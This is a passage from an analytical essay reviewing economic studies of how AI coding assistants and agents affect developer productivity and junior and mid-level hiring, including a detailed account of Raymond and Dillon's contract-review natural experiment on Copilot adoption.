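Automated tests catch only some of these mistakes. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for a standard set of coding problems. In the web-server experiment, however, the code only had to pass the tests.

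Engineers' own complaints are similar. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports 67 substantive answers about how agents take up people's time. About half described wrong or poor output that often looked plausible. Another 21% mentioned prompting and steering agents, and 18% mentioned checking their output. But people who complained about bad output reported saving as many hours as everyone else, so these problems seem to reduce the benefit of agents without canceling it.

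### Do experienced developers gain more?

Three large studies compare how people with different levels of experience or expertise use AI for coding. None randomly assigned the tools, and only two are about agents.

Suproteem Sarkar, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, studied Cursor's agent in 2025. According to Plushcap, companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent arrived. Developers accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate for each standard deviation of extra work experience, which is roughly the gap between a typical developer and one with more experience than five out of six. By contrast, newer and longer-serving staff at Microsoft had accepted Copilot's suggestions at almost the same rate.

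The experienced developers also planned more. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that each standard deviation of experience made developers 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent planning messages before any coding, and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. People who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. Sarkar, quoted in LeadDev, suggests that agents may shift software production from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

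These results fit the argument about specifying and judging, but the differences in planning are small. Acceptance is also a weak measure of success, because experienced developers may feel freer to approve code without asking anyone. Merged pull requests can overstate finished work. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete and agents together raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Cursor also has a commercial interest in such findings. It worked with Sarkar on a later study of developers at 500 companies, which Melas-Kyriazi describes in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* on the company's site.

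The clearest evidence that experienced developers gain more comes from Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2026). They trained a program to recognize AI-written functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of code. The human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then ran the program on open-source Python code that about 160,000 developers published on GitHub between 2019 and 2024.

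By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the longest-active developers for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's output across quarters and estimated that going from no AI to 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits (saved code changes). The increase was 6.2% among senior developers but not statistically significant among early-career developers, despite their heavier use of AI. Senior developers also began combining code libraries in new ways, which suggests that AI helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

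The estimated increases may be too small, since the detector's mistakes tend to hide real effects. A larger doubt is whether AI caused the increases, since developers may use it more in quarters when they have more code to write anyway, and seniors could do this more than juniors. The lack of a significant result for juniors doesn't prove that AI had no effect on them. They may have saved time that didn't show up as extra commits, or the data may be too noisy to detect a modest gain.

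This study's data end in 2024, before most developers used agents, so agents can't explain why it and the Copilot trials disagree about who gains most. The results may differ because developers on GitHub often choose what to build, while a junior at a large company usually gets a task that someone else has already specified. Daniotti and colleagues' suggested explanation, that seniors are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes, would apply to agents as well as earlier assistants.

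Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of Claude Code, a coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified the decisions in the transcripts. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task. This rating depends little on job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice the case the script gets wrong.

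| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that ended with failure and no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Verified success means the model classified the session as successful and found concrete evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Success rates are compared among sessions of the same kind, on the same subject, in the same month and with a similar estimated value. This makes it less likely that experts did better just because they picked easier tasks.

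But the expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript. The model judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. If Claude went wrong for a reason unrelated to the user's expertise, the user could still have seemed less expert. The rating also comes close to directly measuring how well people specify and judge work, so it is not very surprising that people who did these well got better results. Anthropic also sells the product, and it can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

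### People who were never programmers

Anthropic's data also contain the best evidence against the idea that agents make programming skill more valuable. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. If partial success counts, the figures are 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. In Sarkar's study, too, about a quarter of the agent's users were not software engineers.

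If this holds up, it could lower the value of coding skill at every level. A finance department that used to ask a junior programmer for a script to match invoices to payments could have an accountant make it instead. More people could then do routine programming, so each person's programming would be worth less. Senior developers would also lose some of their advantage over non-programmers, but they have other skills to offer.

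There are several reasons not to take the near-tie literally. Anthropic inferred people's occupations from their sessions and could do so for only about 70% of them. People in each occupation also chose their own tasks, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to write than an engineer's change to a payment system, even if both sessions succeed. Anthropic suggests that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Lawyers and accountants who try a coding agent are also probably more technical than their colleagues.

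Some of the new code also doesn't replace work that a programmer would have done. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, respondents gave 44 descriptions of work they had done only because they had an agent, and just one said that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Most respondents were engineers, but an accountant's one-off script written with an agent may also often be work that nobody would have paid a programmer to do.

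The evidence about outsiders and the evidence about expertise can be reconciled, because in both cases it helps to know the subject of the task. For much professional programming, that subject is the software itself. An accountant knows how the books should balance, and a senior developer knows why the payment system locks an account during a transfer and what will fail if an agent removes the lock. A new graduate often lacks such knowledge, and the agent supplies the syntax they do know.

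This is bad news for a junior developer whose main selling point is writing code, but it needn't be bad for a mid-level one. In Anthropic's data, most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, with much less between intermediate and expert. On an ordinary task, a mid-level developer who knows the system may get nearly as much out of an agent as a more expensive senior developer. That might protect mid-level developers' value even as agents take over much of the coding they were hired to do.

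This advantage depends on code remaining difficult to check, though. Newsroom America attributes AI's gains in coding to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success and is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. It is therefore harder to train models to judge whether code will still be easy to change in two years than to find bugs that a better test would have caught. Developers who are valuable mainly because they find such bugs may not keep their advantage for long.

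## How Copilot adoption changed hiring at 5,414 firms

The most direct evidence on whether companies keep hiring juniors after buying a coding assistant comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). Experiments on individual developers can't show this. Lindsey Raymond, an economist at MIT, also co-wrote the customer-support study that found the largest gains among novices. Eleanor Dillon works at Microsoft Research. Raymond and Dillon matched GitHub's records of which companies bought Copilot, and when, to monthly data on those companies' staff from January 2021 to June 2025.

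All 5,414 companies already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI service for storing, reviewing and releasing code. Together they employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of the US programming workforce. The average company is 47 years old and has about 8,300 employees, of whom 823 do technical work such as software, data or infrastructure engineering. The business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. Later versions added a chat window for questions about the company's own code. By mid-2025, 62% of the companies had bought Copilot, usually for most of their technical staff.

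The staff data come from Revelio Labs, a company that builds employment records from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. Some kinds of workers are less likely to have a profile, so the company gives more weight to those who do. In an example from the company's *FAQs*, if 90% of American engineers have a profile, each profile counts as 1.1 people.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

Companies that bought Copilot already differed from those that didn't, so directly comparing their hiring can't isolate Copilot's effect. Before the launch, the buyers made new hires equal to 2.8% of their workforce in a typical month, compared with 2.15% at the other companies. Their headcount had grown by 10.5% in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4% at the others. They were also more than twice as large on average and employed a larger share of technical staff.

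Technical hiring across the sample began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the launch, and it fell further at the future buyers because they had hired so heavily in the 2021 boom. Raymond and Dillon show that simply comparing the two groups before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is therefore misleading. In that comparison, technical hiring at the buyers falls by 10.1% relative to the others, mostly because it had peaked during the boom. Technical headcount rises by 6.7%, mostly because the people hired at the peak were still on the payroll. A researcher who ignored the boom could mistake the first result for evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second for evidence that it creates them.

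The problem could affect other research on Copilot. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was associated with a 3–5% higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, mostly at entry level.

### Contract reviews set before Copilot existed

Raymond and Dillon used the GitHub sales department's calendar, which led some companies to buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

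At a large company, lawyers, security staff and the finance department usually all have to approve a new tool before a developer can install it, and getting them together takes months. At GitHub Enterprise customers, these people already meet GitHub's sales staff, typically once a year, to review the contract. Buying Copilot at that meeting is much easier than starting a separate approval process. Even before Copilot existed, companies made most changes to their contracts around these reviews. The share adding licenses for the basic service rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

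Raymond and Dillon took each company's next review date from GitHub's December 2022 records, a month before the launch. The dates were spread over the following year, so a company with a March review had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot eight months before one with a November review. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still awaiting review.

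Economists call a situation like this a natural experiment. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) illustrates the idea with a study of schooling by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger. American children born in the same year start school together but may leave when they reach a certain age, so those born earlier in the year can leave with less education. People born in the first quarter did have less education on average, and they earned less as adults. Because the time of year someone is born is a matter of chance, the researchers could use birth dates to estimate how much the extra schooling raised earnings.

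The instrument is the birth date in that study and the review date in this one. An instrument changes how likely someone is to get a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The second condition is harder to establish, because nobody can prove that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot.

Before the launch, companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, growth, shares of juniors and industries, but those with early reviews were larger. GitHub's sales staff earn commission on the value of a contract, so years earlier they had signed up the largest customers at the start of the year, and those companies' reviews still fell early. Allowing larger companies or particular industries to follow their own hiring trends barely changed the estimate for technical hiring. There is also no sign that companies bought Copilot early because a review was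 coming. In each month before the review, about 4% of the companies that had not yet bought it did so, and that share jumped in the month of the review.

### From a review date to the effect of Copilot

Most companies would have made the same decision about Copilot whatever their review date. Some were keen enough to buy it at once, and others still hadn't bought it a year after the review. The review changed what only a few companies did, so the average difference in hiring between reviewed and unreviewed companies understates the change in hiring at those few.

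The Wald ratio corrects for this by dividing the change in hiring by the change in adoption, much as Cui and colleagues did with pull requests and Copilot use. Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was lower by 0.073 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 7%. The share of companies with Copilot was higher by 0.215, or 21.5 percentage points. The ratio is

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340,

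and converting that from logarithms gives a fall of 29%. In plainer terms, if only about a fifth of the companies changed their behavior and the average across all of them fell by 7%, then hiring at that fifth must have fallen several times as much. From a starting point of about 55 technical hires a quarter, a fall of 29% leaves 39.

| Quarters after review | Technical hires, all reviewed companies | Extra share with Copilot | Technical hires, companies that adopted because of the review | 95% confidence interval |
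|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2% | 6 points | −31% | −74% to +42% |
| 2 | −5% | 11 points | −37% | −70% to +9% |
| 3 | −6% | 16 points | −32% | −64% to +5% |
| 4 | −7% | 21.5 points | −29% | −61% to +9% |

The average fall grew as more companies adopted Copilot, so the ratio stayed fairly steady, as one would expect if Copilot were the cause. But every interval in the last column includes zero, and the 29% could easily be 10% or 50%. The evidence that hiring fell at all is stronger in the monthly data. A year after the review, technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at companies still waiting, a statistically significant difference. That figure covers all reviewed companies and comes from a separate calculation, so it can't replace the 7% in the ratio above.

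The estimates also changed slightly between versions. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon estimated that technical hiring fell by 36%, using monthly data, and that junior software engineering hires fell by 45%. Both intervals excluded zero. The November paper gives 34% for the monthly calculation and about 40% for juniors, and the interval for juniors now includes zero. That such a small change made the junior result statistically insignificant is a good reason to give little weight to whether it passes the significance threshold.

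The ratio applies only to companies that bought Copilot because of their review. Enthusiasts that bought it immediately may have reacted differently.

### Fewer openings and no visible layoffs

Companies adjusted by hiring fewer people. A year after a review, separations from technical jobs were 2.9% higher, well within the range of chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12% across all reviewed companies. The evidence is much weaker for the companies that adopted because of their review, where separations rose by an estimated 17%, with an interval from a 28% fall to an 89% rise. Mass layoffs at the typical reviewed company are therefore very unlikely, but a moderate increase in separations at the companies most affected is still possible.

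Technical headcount didn't change detectably in the first year either, because a company hires few people in a month compared with the number it employs. The average company hired 17.7 technical workers a month. A 7.6% cut is about 1.35 fewer a month, or 16 over a year, which is 2% of a technical staff of 823. The measured change in headcount was −1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap would reach about 3.5% after two years if hiring stayed down, which is roughly the smallest change their data could detect.

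Companies also seem to have wanted fewer people, rather than had trouble finding them. Open technical job advertisements had fallen by about 14% four quarters after the review, although this estimate is imprecise. There was no clear change in how long advertisements stayed up, which should have increased if companies had been searching harder for scarce candidates with AI skills.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's model holds a firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any extra hiring that would follow if Copilot made software cheaper and companies took on more projects. Raymond and Dillon's figures include any such hiring. In the first year, it wasn't enough at large companies to make up for the hiring that Copilot replaced.

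### Juniors hired mainly to write code

Technical jobs differ a lot in how much coding they involve. To measure this, Raymond and Dillon used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate from descriptions of jobs that people had started between 2018 and 2022 how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. They withheld the job title and seniority from the model. Software engineers scored highest at 47%, followed by application developers (36%), data engineers (33%) and quality assurance engineers (22%). Infrastructure engineers scored 19%, cybersecurity engineers 15%, systems engineers 7% and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products, 5%.

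Hiring fell in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding. The estimated change in junior hiring was negative in all four of the roles with the most coding and positive in the other four, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in a role's coding, roughly the difference between a quality assurance engineer and an application developer, was associated with 6.8% fewer junior hires. Companies did not cut junior hiring across the board, as they often do in a recession. Nor did overall hiring clearly fall most in the jobs with the most coding, as it should have if AI simply replaced coding.

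| Group | Hires, all reviewed companies | Hires, companies that adopted because of the review | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon describe experienced hiring as unchanged. There is no detectable change, but the interval in the table is wide enough to include a large fall or a large rise. The gap between junior and experienced hiring is much more certain when they pool all eight technical roles. In that analysis, the gap is clearly larger in the coding-heavy roles than in the others.

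The mix of roles that juniors were hired into also changed. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into one of the four coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption cuts this to 52%. That second figure depends partly on an estimated increase in junior hiring for infrastructure, security and other less code-intensive roles, where Raymond and Dillon see no clear change. If hiring in those roles had stayed flat, the share would have dropped to about 61%. A graduate who can also run servers or secure a network seems to have been less affected than one who can only program, but the estimates are too uncertain to conclude that companies are replacing their junior programmers with junior systems engineers.

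Raymond and Dillon point out that a change in how much software a company makes would affect demand for juniors and experienced staff alike, so it can't explain why hiring of the two groups diverged. That leaves two explanations. Juniors may have become so much faster that companies needed fewer of them, or some of their work may have gone to other people.

It seems at least as likely to me that the work went to other people. Copilot in 2023 couldn't take over a junior's job, because someone still had to prompt it and put the pieces together. But an experienced engineer could use it to finish a small, clear task in the time it took to explain the task to a junior. Junior tasks are often easy to separate from the rest of a project, which is why seniors could delegate them. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from design decisions and work with other teams. The hiring data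 don't record who did which task, so they can't show how much each mechanism contributed.

The hiring data cannot show whether Copilot had already saved companies any work when they cut hiring. Managers plan recruitment in advance, and some may have cut it because they expected Copilot to make juniors unnecessary.

### What changed for mid-level developers

Like Hosseini and Lichtinger's research, this study has no separate category for mid-level developers. Revelio Labs grades jobs on seven levels, from interns to chief executives, and Raymond and Dillon call everyone above the bottom two levels "experienced". In the July slides, this group has the more accurate label "Mid/Senior workers". Some mid-level developers are probably in the junior group too, since junior software engineers at these companies started their jobs an average of 4.8 years after finishing a bachelor's degree, compared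 with 8.7 years for experienced ones. Both averages are rough because degree dates are missing for about half of the jobs.

Companies may have hired as many experienced software engineers as before, but they became choosier about them. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new hires for these jobs had about 1.3 more years since their degree than before, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Junior hires' qualifications didn't detectably change.

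An increase of 1.3 years in average experience could accompany a large drop in mid-level hiring, even if the total number of experienced hires stays flat. Suppose a company hires ten experienced engineers a year, five with 5 years' experience and five with 12, for an average of 8.5 years. If it switches to three with 5 years and seven with 12, the average rises to 9.9 and it hires 40% fewer mid-level developers. These numbers are invented, and other combinations would also fit, but they show why a flat total offers mid-level developers little reassurance.

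The size of the increase is hard to believe, though, and I would trust it less than the direction. The 1.3 years is an average over all reviewed companies, and adoption at this point was only about 19 percentage points higher than it would have been without the review. If the whole increase came from companies that adopted because of their review, their recruits would need to average nearly seven more years of experience, on top of an average of under nine. Raymond and Dillon don't make this calculation. Probably either the true increase is near the bottom of its range, which runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 years, or something besides Copilot contributed.

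External hires into experienced engineering jobs also fell by about 13% across reviewed companies, while the number of these jobs filled by people already at the company didn't change significantly. Mid-level developers seeking a more senior job with their current employer therefore seem to have kept their chances, while those applying from another company faced fewer openings and more experienced competition. This could be because knowing a particular company's systems has become more valuable. A simpler possible explanation is that managers who are unsure how many people they will need prefer candidates they already know. Among juniors, internal and external hiring fell by similar amounts.

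### Could something other than Copilot explain it?

A contract review might coincide with when a company sets its budget and hiring plans. To test for this, Raymond and Dillon treated Copilot as if it had launched a year earlier and looked at hiring after the 2022 reviews. If the reviews themselves reduced hiring, the same drop should have appeared then. They found no significant effect on technical hiring or separations, or on software engineers at either level.

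This test is limited because Copilot's launch cuts off the data two quarters after the earlier reviews, and the fall in hiring after the real reviews mostly appeared in the third and fourth quarters. For technical workers as a whole, hiring was an estimated 3% lower two quarters after the earlier reviews and 5% lower two quarters after the real ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. The result for junior software engineers is more reassuring, because their hiring was almost flat after the earlier reviews. Raymond and Dillon also argue that a budget decision should affect hiring quickly, whereas the fall came gradually as companies rolled out Copilot.

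A general hiring freeze, or the purchase of AI tools for the whole office, should have affected the hiring of other professionals too. Accountants are a useful comparison because almost every company in the sample employs them, and they can use chatbots for much of their work but have no use for Copilot. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after a review. The July slides show no change for financial analysts either. GitHub's sales force sold no other AI product, so the review didn't give firms a chance to buy something else that might have replaced programmers. Firms also kept hiring systems and infrastructure engineers at a steady rate, which counts against a freeze confined to the technology department. These comparisons make me fairly confident that the fall in junior software engineering hires had something to do with Copilot.

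Another possibility is that companies still wanted the work done by people but moved it to cheaper countries. India is the main one, and 58% of the companies had technical staff there in 2021–2022. Coding assistants might make offshore staff more useful by helping engineers in Bangalore understand a system that colleagues in Boston had built. But they might also reduce the need for offshore staff, because companies often send abroad the tasks that are easiest to specify, which are also easy to give to AI.

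Raymond and Dillon found no sign that technical hiring shifted to India. Four quarters after a review, it was an estimated 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the companies' home countries. But the uncertainty range for India runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%, so the study could have missed a sizable shift in either direction.

### How much of the hiring slump was due to Copilot?

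Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring in the sample fell 29%, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per company per quarter. By coincidence, the estimated effect of Copilot on companies that adopted it because of their review is also a 29% fall. Copilot adoption doesn't explain the whole decline in the sample, because only about half of the companies had adopted it by 2024 and hiring also dropped at those that never did. The average monthly hiring rate at companies that never adopted it fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

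Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the slump under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Hires lost per company per quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Every company had the average effect of reaching a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Among adopters, only those that adopted because of the review cut hiring | 3 | 19% |
| All adopters cut hiring as much as those that adopted because of the review | 8.1 | 51% |

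The 19% figure is closest to the evidence but is probably too low, because it assumes that the companies most eager to buy Copilot didn't change their hiring at all. The 51% figure assumes that they reacted exactly like companies that waited for a convenient meeting. Early buyers might have reacted less, since they started with a weaker version of the tool and may have expanded more. If they reacted more, even 51% is too low. Raymond and Dillon conclude that market-wide conditions account for at least half of the slump. These conditions may include higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a change in how the US taxes software research, but the study's method can't separate their effects.

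If a junior developer failed to find a job at one of these companies in 2024, the general slump was therefore a more likely cause than Copilot. However, Copilot's effect could outlast the slump.

### Smaller companies and newer tools

The sample consists almost entirely of large, established employers that had been running complicated software for years. A startup might respond to cheaper software by hiring more programmers to build more of it, but it might not. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that the loss of employment growth among Danish AI adopters came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

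The estimates also leave out any work that juniors found elsewhere after these companies didn't hire them, so they may overstate job losses across the economy. But they could understate those losses if adopters used Copilot to take customers from competitors that then cut jobs. The data don't include wages, so they can't show whether the juniors who were still hired had to accept lower pay.

Microsoft's involvement is again a reason for some caution, because it employs Dillon and has funded Raymond through a fellowship. It is not obvious which way any bias would run. Microsoft sells tools to programmers and has little wish to be known for reducing entry-level programming jobs, but some of its customers might see a 29% cut in hiring as a reason to buy those tools.

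A bigger problem with applying the results now is their age. The staff data run to June 2025, but the main estimates cover only the year after each company's first review, which for most was in 2023. At that time, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Raymond and Dillon think that agents could reduce junior hiring further and begin to affect more senior jobs. They also think that hiring could recover if companies had expected too much of Copilot, or if they run short of senior engineers because they trained too few juniors. If companies cut hiring in 2023 and 2024 because Copilot was already saving them work, agents that can finish whole tasks give them a reason to cut more. If they cut it because they expected savings that Copilot didn't deliver, some of those junior jobs could have come back before agents were good enough to do them.

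## Other comparisons of firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Three more studies compare employers that adopted AI with those that did not, and their main results conflict. One, using American résumé data, found that junior employment fell by about 9% at adopting firms. Another found that employment barely changed at firms whose engineers got coding tools. The third found that Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not cut young workers any more than other workplaces did. The results conflict partly because the researchers differed in whether they counted juniors or the whole workforce.

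### More code, but little more finished software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, late enough to include the use of coding agents. They combine GitHub's log of code changes with staff lists, calendars, usage of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and entries from Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them as done. This let Chen and Stratton follow work from the first saved change to the finished feature. They compared firms that adopted a tool early with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

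| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change; a rise above 12% is ruled out |

These gains are at the low end of what other researchers have found. Chen and Stratton think this is because their figures are averages for everyone at an adopting firm, including engineers who rarely used the tool.

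The researchers measured finished software by counting Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and epics, which are whole features or projects. A team might finish the same number of tasks but take on bigger ones, so the researchers also trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length didn't change.

In its account of an early draft, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish suggests several reasons for the gap. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or tidying old code, and cautious managers often use AI on backlogs of minor bugs instead of features that customers would notice. In that draft, code quality didn't seem to have suffered. In the August 2026 version, code review had become harder at firms that adopted agents. Jellyfish sells software for finding hold-ups in engineering work, so it stands to benefit from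 this kind of diagnosis, but its agreement with the researchers let it check the paper only for confidential information.

### The code-review bottleneck

Another engineer normally reviews a change before it becomes part of the shared program, and may ask for revisions. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Agents therefore sped up an earlier stage of the work but slowed review.

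A large gain in coding speed can lead to a smaller gain in finished work. In an invented example, a team has 100 working hours a week. Each change takes five hours to write, two to review and three for everything else, such as deciding what to build and releasing it, so the team finishes ten changes a week. An agent then lets the engineers write 30% more code per hour.

| Step | Hours per change | Changes per week | Gain over the start |
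|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 10.0 | 10.0 | |
| Writing speeds up by 30% | 8.8 | 11.3 | +13% |
| Each review also takes 30% longer | 9.4 | 10.6 | +6% |
| One more change in five needs an extra hour of revision | 9.6 | 10.4 | +4% |

More than half of the gain is lost in the first step because writing takes up only half of the team's time. Slower reviews and extra revisions then cancel most of the rest.

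In the example, anyone on the team can review changes. If only the senior engineers can, they need about 27 hours a week for first reviews instead of 20. If they can't spare the extra seven hours, they will review fewer than eight changes a week, and the team will finish less software than it did before it had the agent.

Demirer and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their GitHub data. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more AI output does little to make up for a shortage of human work at another stage. They also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

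This helps to explain why employment might stay flat. Productivity in Bessen's formula means finished software per hour of work, so the gain in the example is 4%, not 30%. A 4% gain would reduce the hours employers need by 2% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and increase them by 4% if it is 2.

The shortage of reviewers is less reassuring for juniors, who can't yet check other people's code. A team short of reviewers has a reason to spend the same money on an experienced engineer instead, even if it keeps the same number of engineers.

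### What the flat employment figures leave open

Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment. For the adoption of agents, their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, counted from LinkedIn profiles, and a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers, counted from activity on Jellyfish.

The limit for engineers still allows for a large fall in junior employment. If a quarter of a firm's engineers are juniors, losing half of them would shrink its engineering staff by only 12.5%. Chen and Stratton's main employment estimates don't separate juniors from seniors, so they can't show whether junior employment fell in this way.

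The comparison also depends on when firms adopted AI. Chen and Stratton argue that some firms take longer than others to approve a new tool for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but a fast-growing firm can also press its lawyers to approve a tool sooner, so adoption timing is a weaker basis for comparison than the contract-review dates that Raymond and Dillon used.

### Firms that advertised for AI integrators

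Hosseini and Lichtinger tested their model of junior and senior tasks, described earlier, on the résumés of about 65 million American workers at 281,000 firms between 2015 and early 2025. Few firms announce that they have adopted AI, so the researchers looked for signs of adoption in job advertisements.

They searched 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LangChain" and "prompt engineering", and found about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to identify about 132,000 that sought a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. Any firm with at least one such advertisement counts as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but have 16% of the jobs.

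An insurer that advertises for an engineer to build a claims assistant would count as an adopter, but a software company whose programmers all use Copilot would not, unless it had also advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they miss such adopters and expect this to make their estimates too small. To check the firms they did identify, they looked at how people describe their jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms, from a starting level of about 3%.

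Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it had dropped about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and this continued. The fall in junior jobs was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, a group that includes software developers. By early 2025, junior employment in those occupations had dropped about 7% relative to the least exposed ones, when comparing adopters with other firms.

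Slower hiring explains the whole fall in junior employment. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. The drop in departures offset about a quarter of the drop in hiring. Promotions out of junior jobs rose slightly, but far too little to matter.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the loss of 4.0 junior hires as a drop of about 80% from an average of 5.06. That average seems to cover every firm in the sample, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop was probably nearer 27%. That would suggest they became more selective about juniors rather than nearly stopped hiring them.

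They also tested whether juniors had taken over senior tasks, the only effect in their model that favors juniors. They used a language model to match each of 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. Tasks that AI could do disappeared from junior advertisements more often at adopters than at other firms, but this was not true of senior advertisements. Tasks that had mainly belonged to seniors didn't move into junior advertisements.

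This fits the pessimistic prediction, in which AI does juniors' work itself, but the evidence is not strong. In the analysis of juniors alone, the loss of exposed tasks falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimates for senior tasks are too imprecise to rule out a shift toward juniors about as large as the loss. Job advertisements also describe what employers ask for, which may differ from what people do once hired.

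### Were the adopters different anyway?

Adopters averaged 546 employees and other firms averaged 108. Adopters were also more likely to be in the information sector (24% against 6%), and more of their juniors worked in highly exposed jobs (47% against 22%). The end of the pandemic hiring boom could therefore have hit adopters harder.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters did not first rise relative to other firms, as it should have if a boom and bust explained the result. They also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, after removing any change that affected all juniors or all seniors in an industry, and still found a fall of about 9%. A general hiring freeze could explain that only if it hit juniors harder at adopters than at similar firms.

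One test of whether adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates compared how firms responded to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021. Junior employment reacted no more at adopters than at other firms. But rates rose much faster in 2022 and 2023 than in those years, so the test is only partly reassuring.

Adopters cut junior hiring in all seven sectors that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined, including education and health care, which is further evidence against a slump confined to technology as the explanation. Their closest result to one for software firms is for the information sector, where the fall in junior hiring was also statistically significant. Software developers hold only about 13% of the jobs in that sector, which also includes publishers and news organizations, so the result doesn't measure how much hiring of junior programmers fell.

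Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) study 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements. They argue that it is too early to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are also those in which people most often work from home. Managers may avoid hiring beginners whom they would have to train over video calls. Hosseini and Lichtinger's industry controls would not account for this if the firms with the most remote staff in an industry were also the most likely to advertise for integrators.

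The timing is also odd, because junior employment across all the eventual adopters began to fall within months of the end of 2022, by which point only about one in twenty had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to do the work soon, and slower hiring is cheaper than later layoffs. IBM's chief executive, for example, said in May 2023 that the company expected to pause hiring for about 7,800 jobs that AI could replace.

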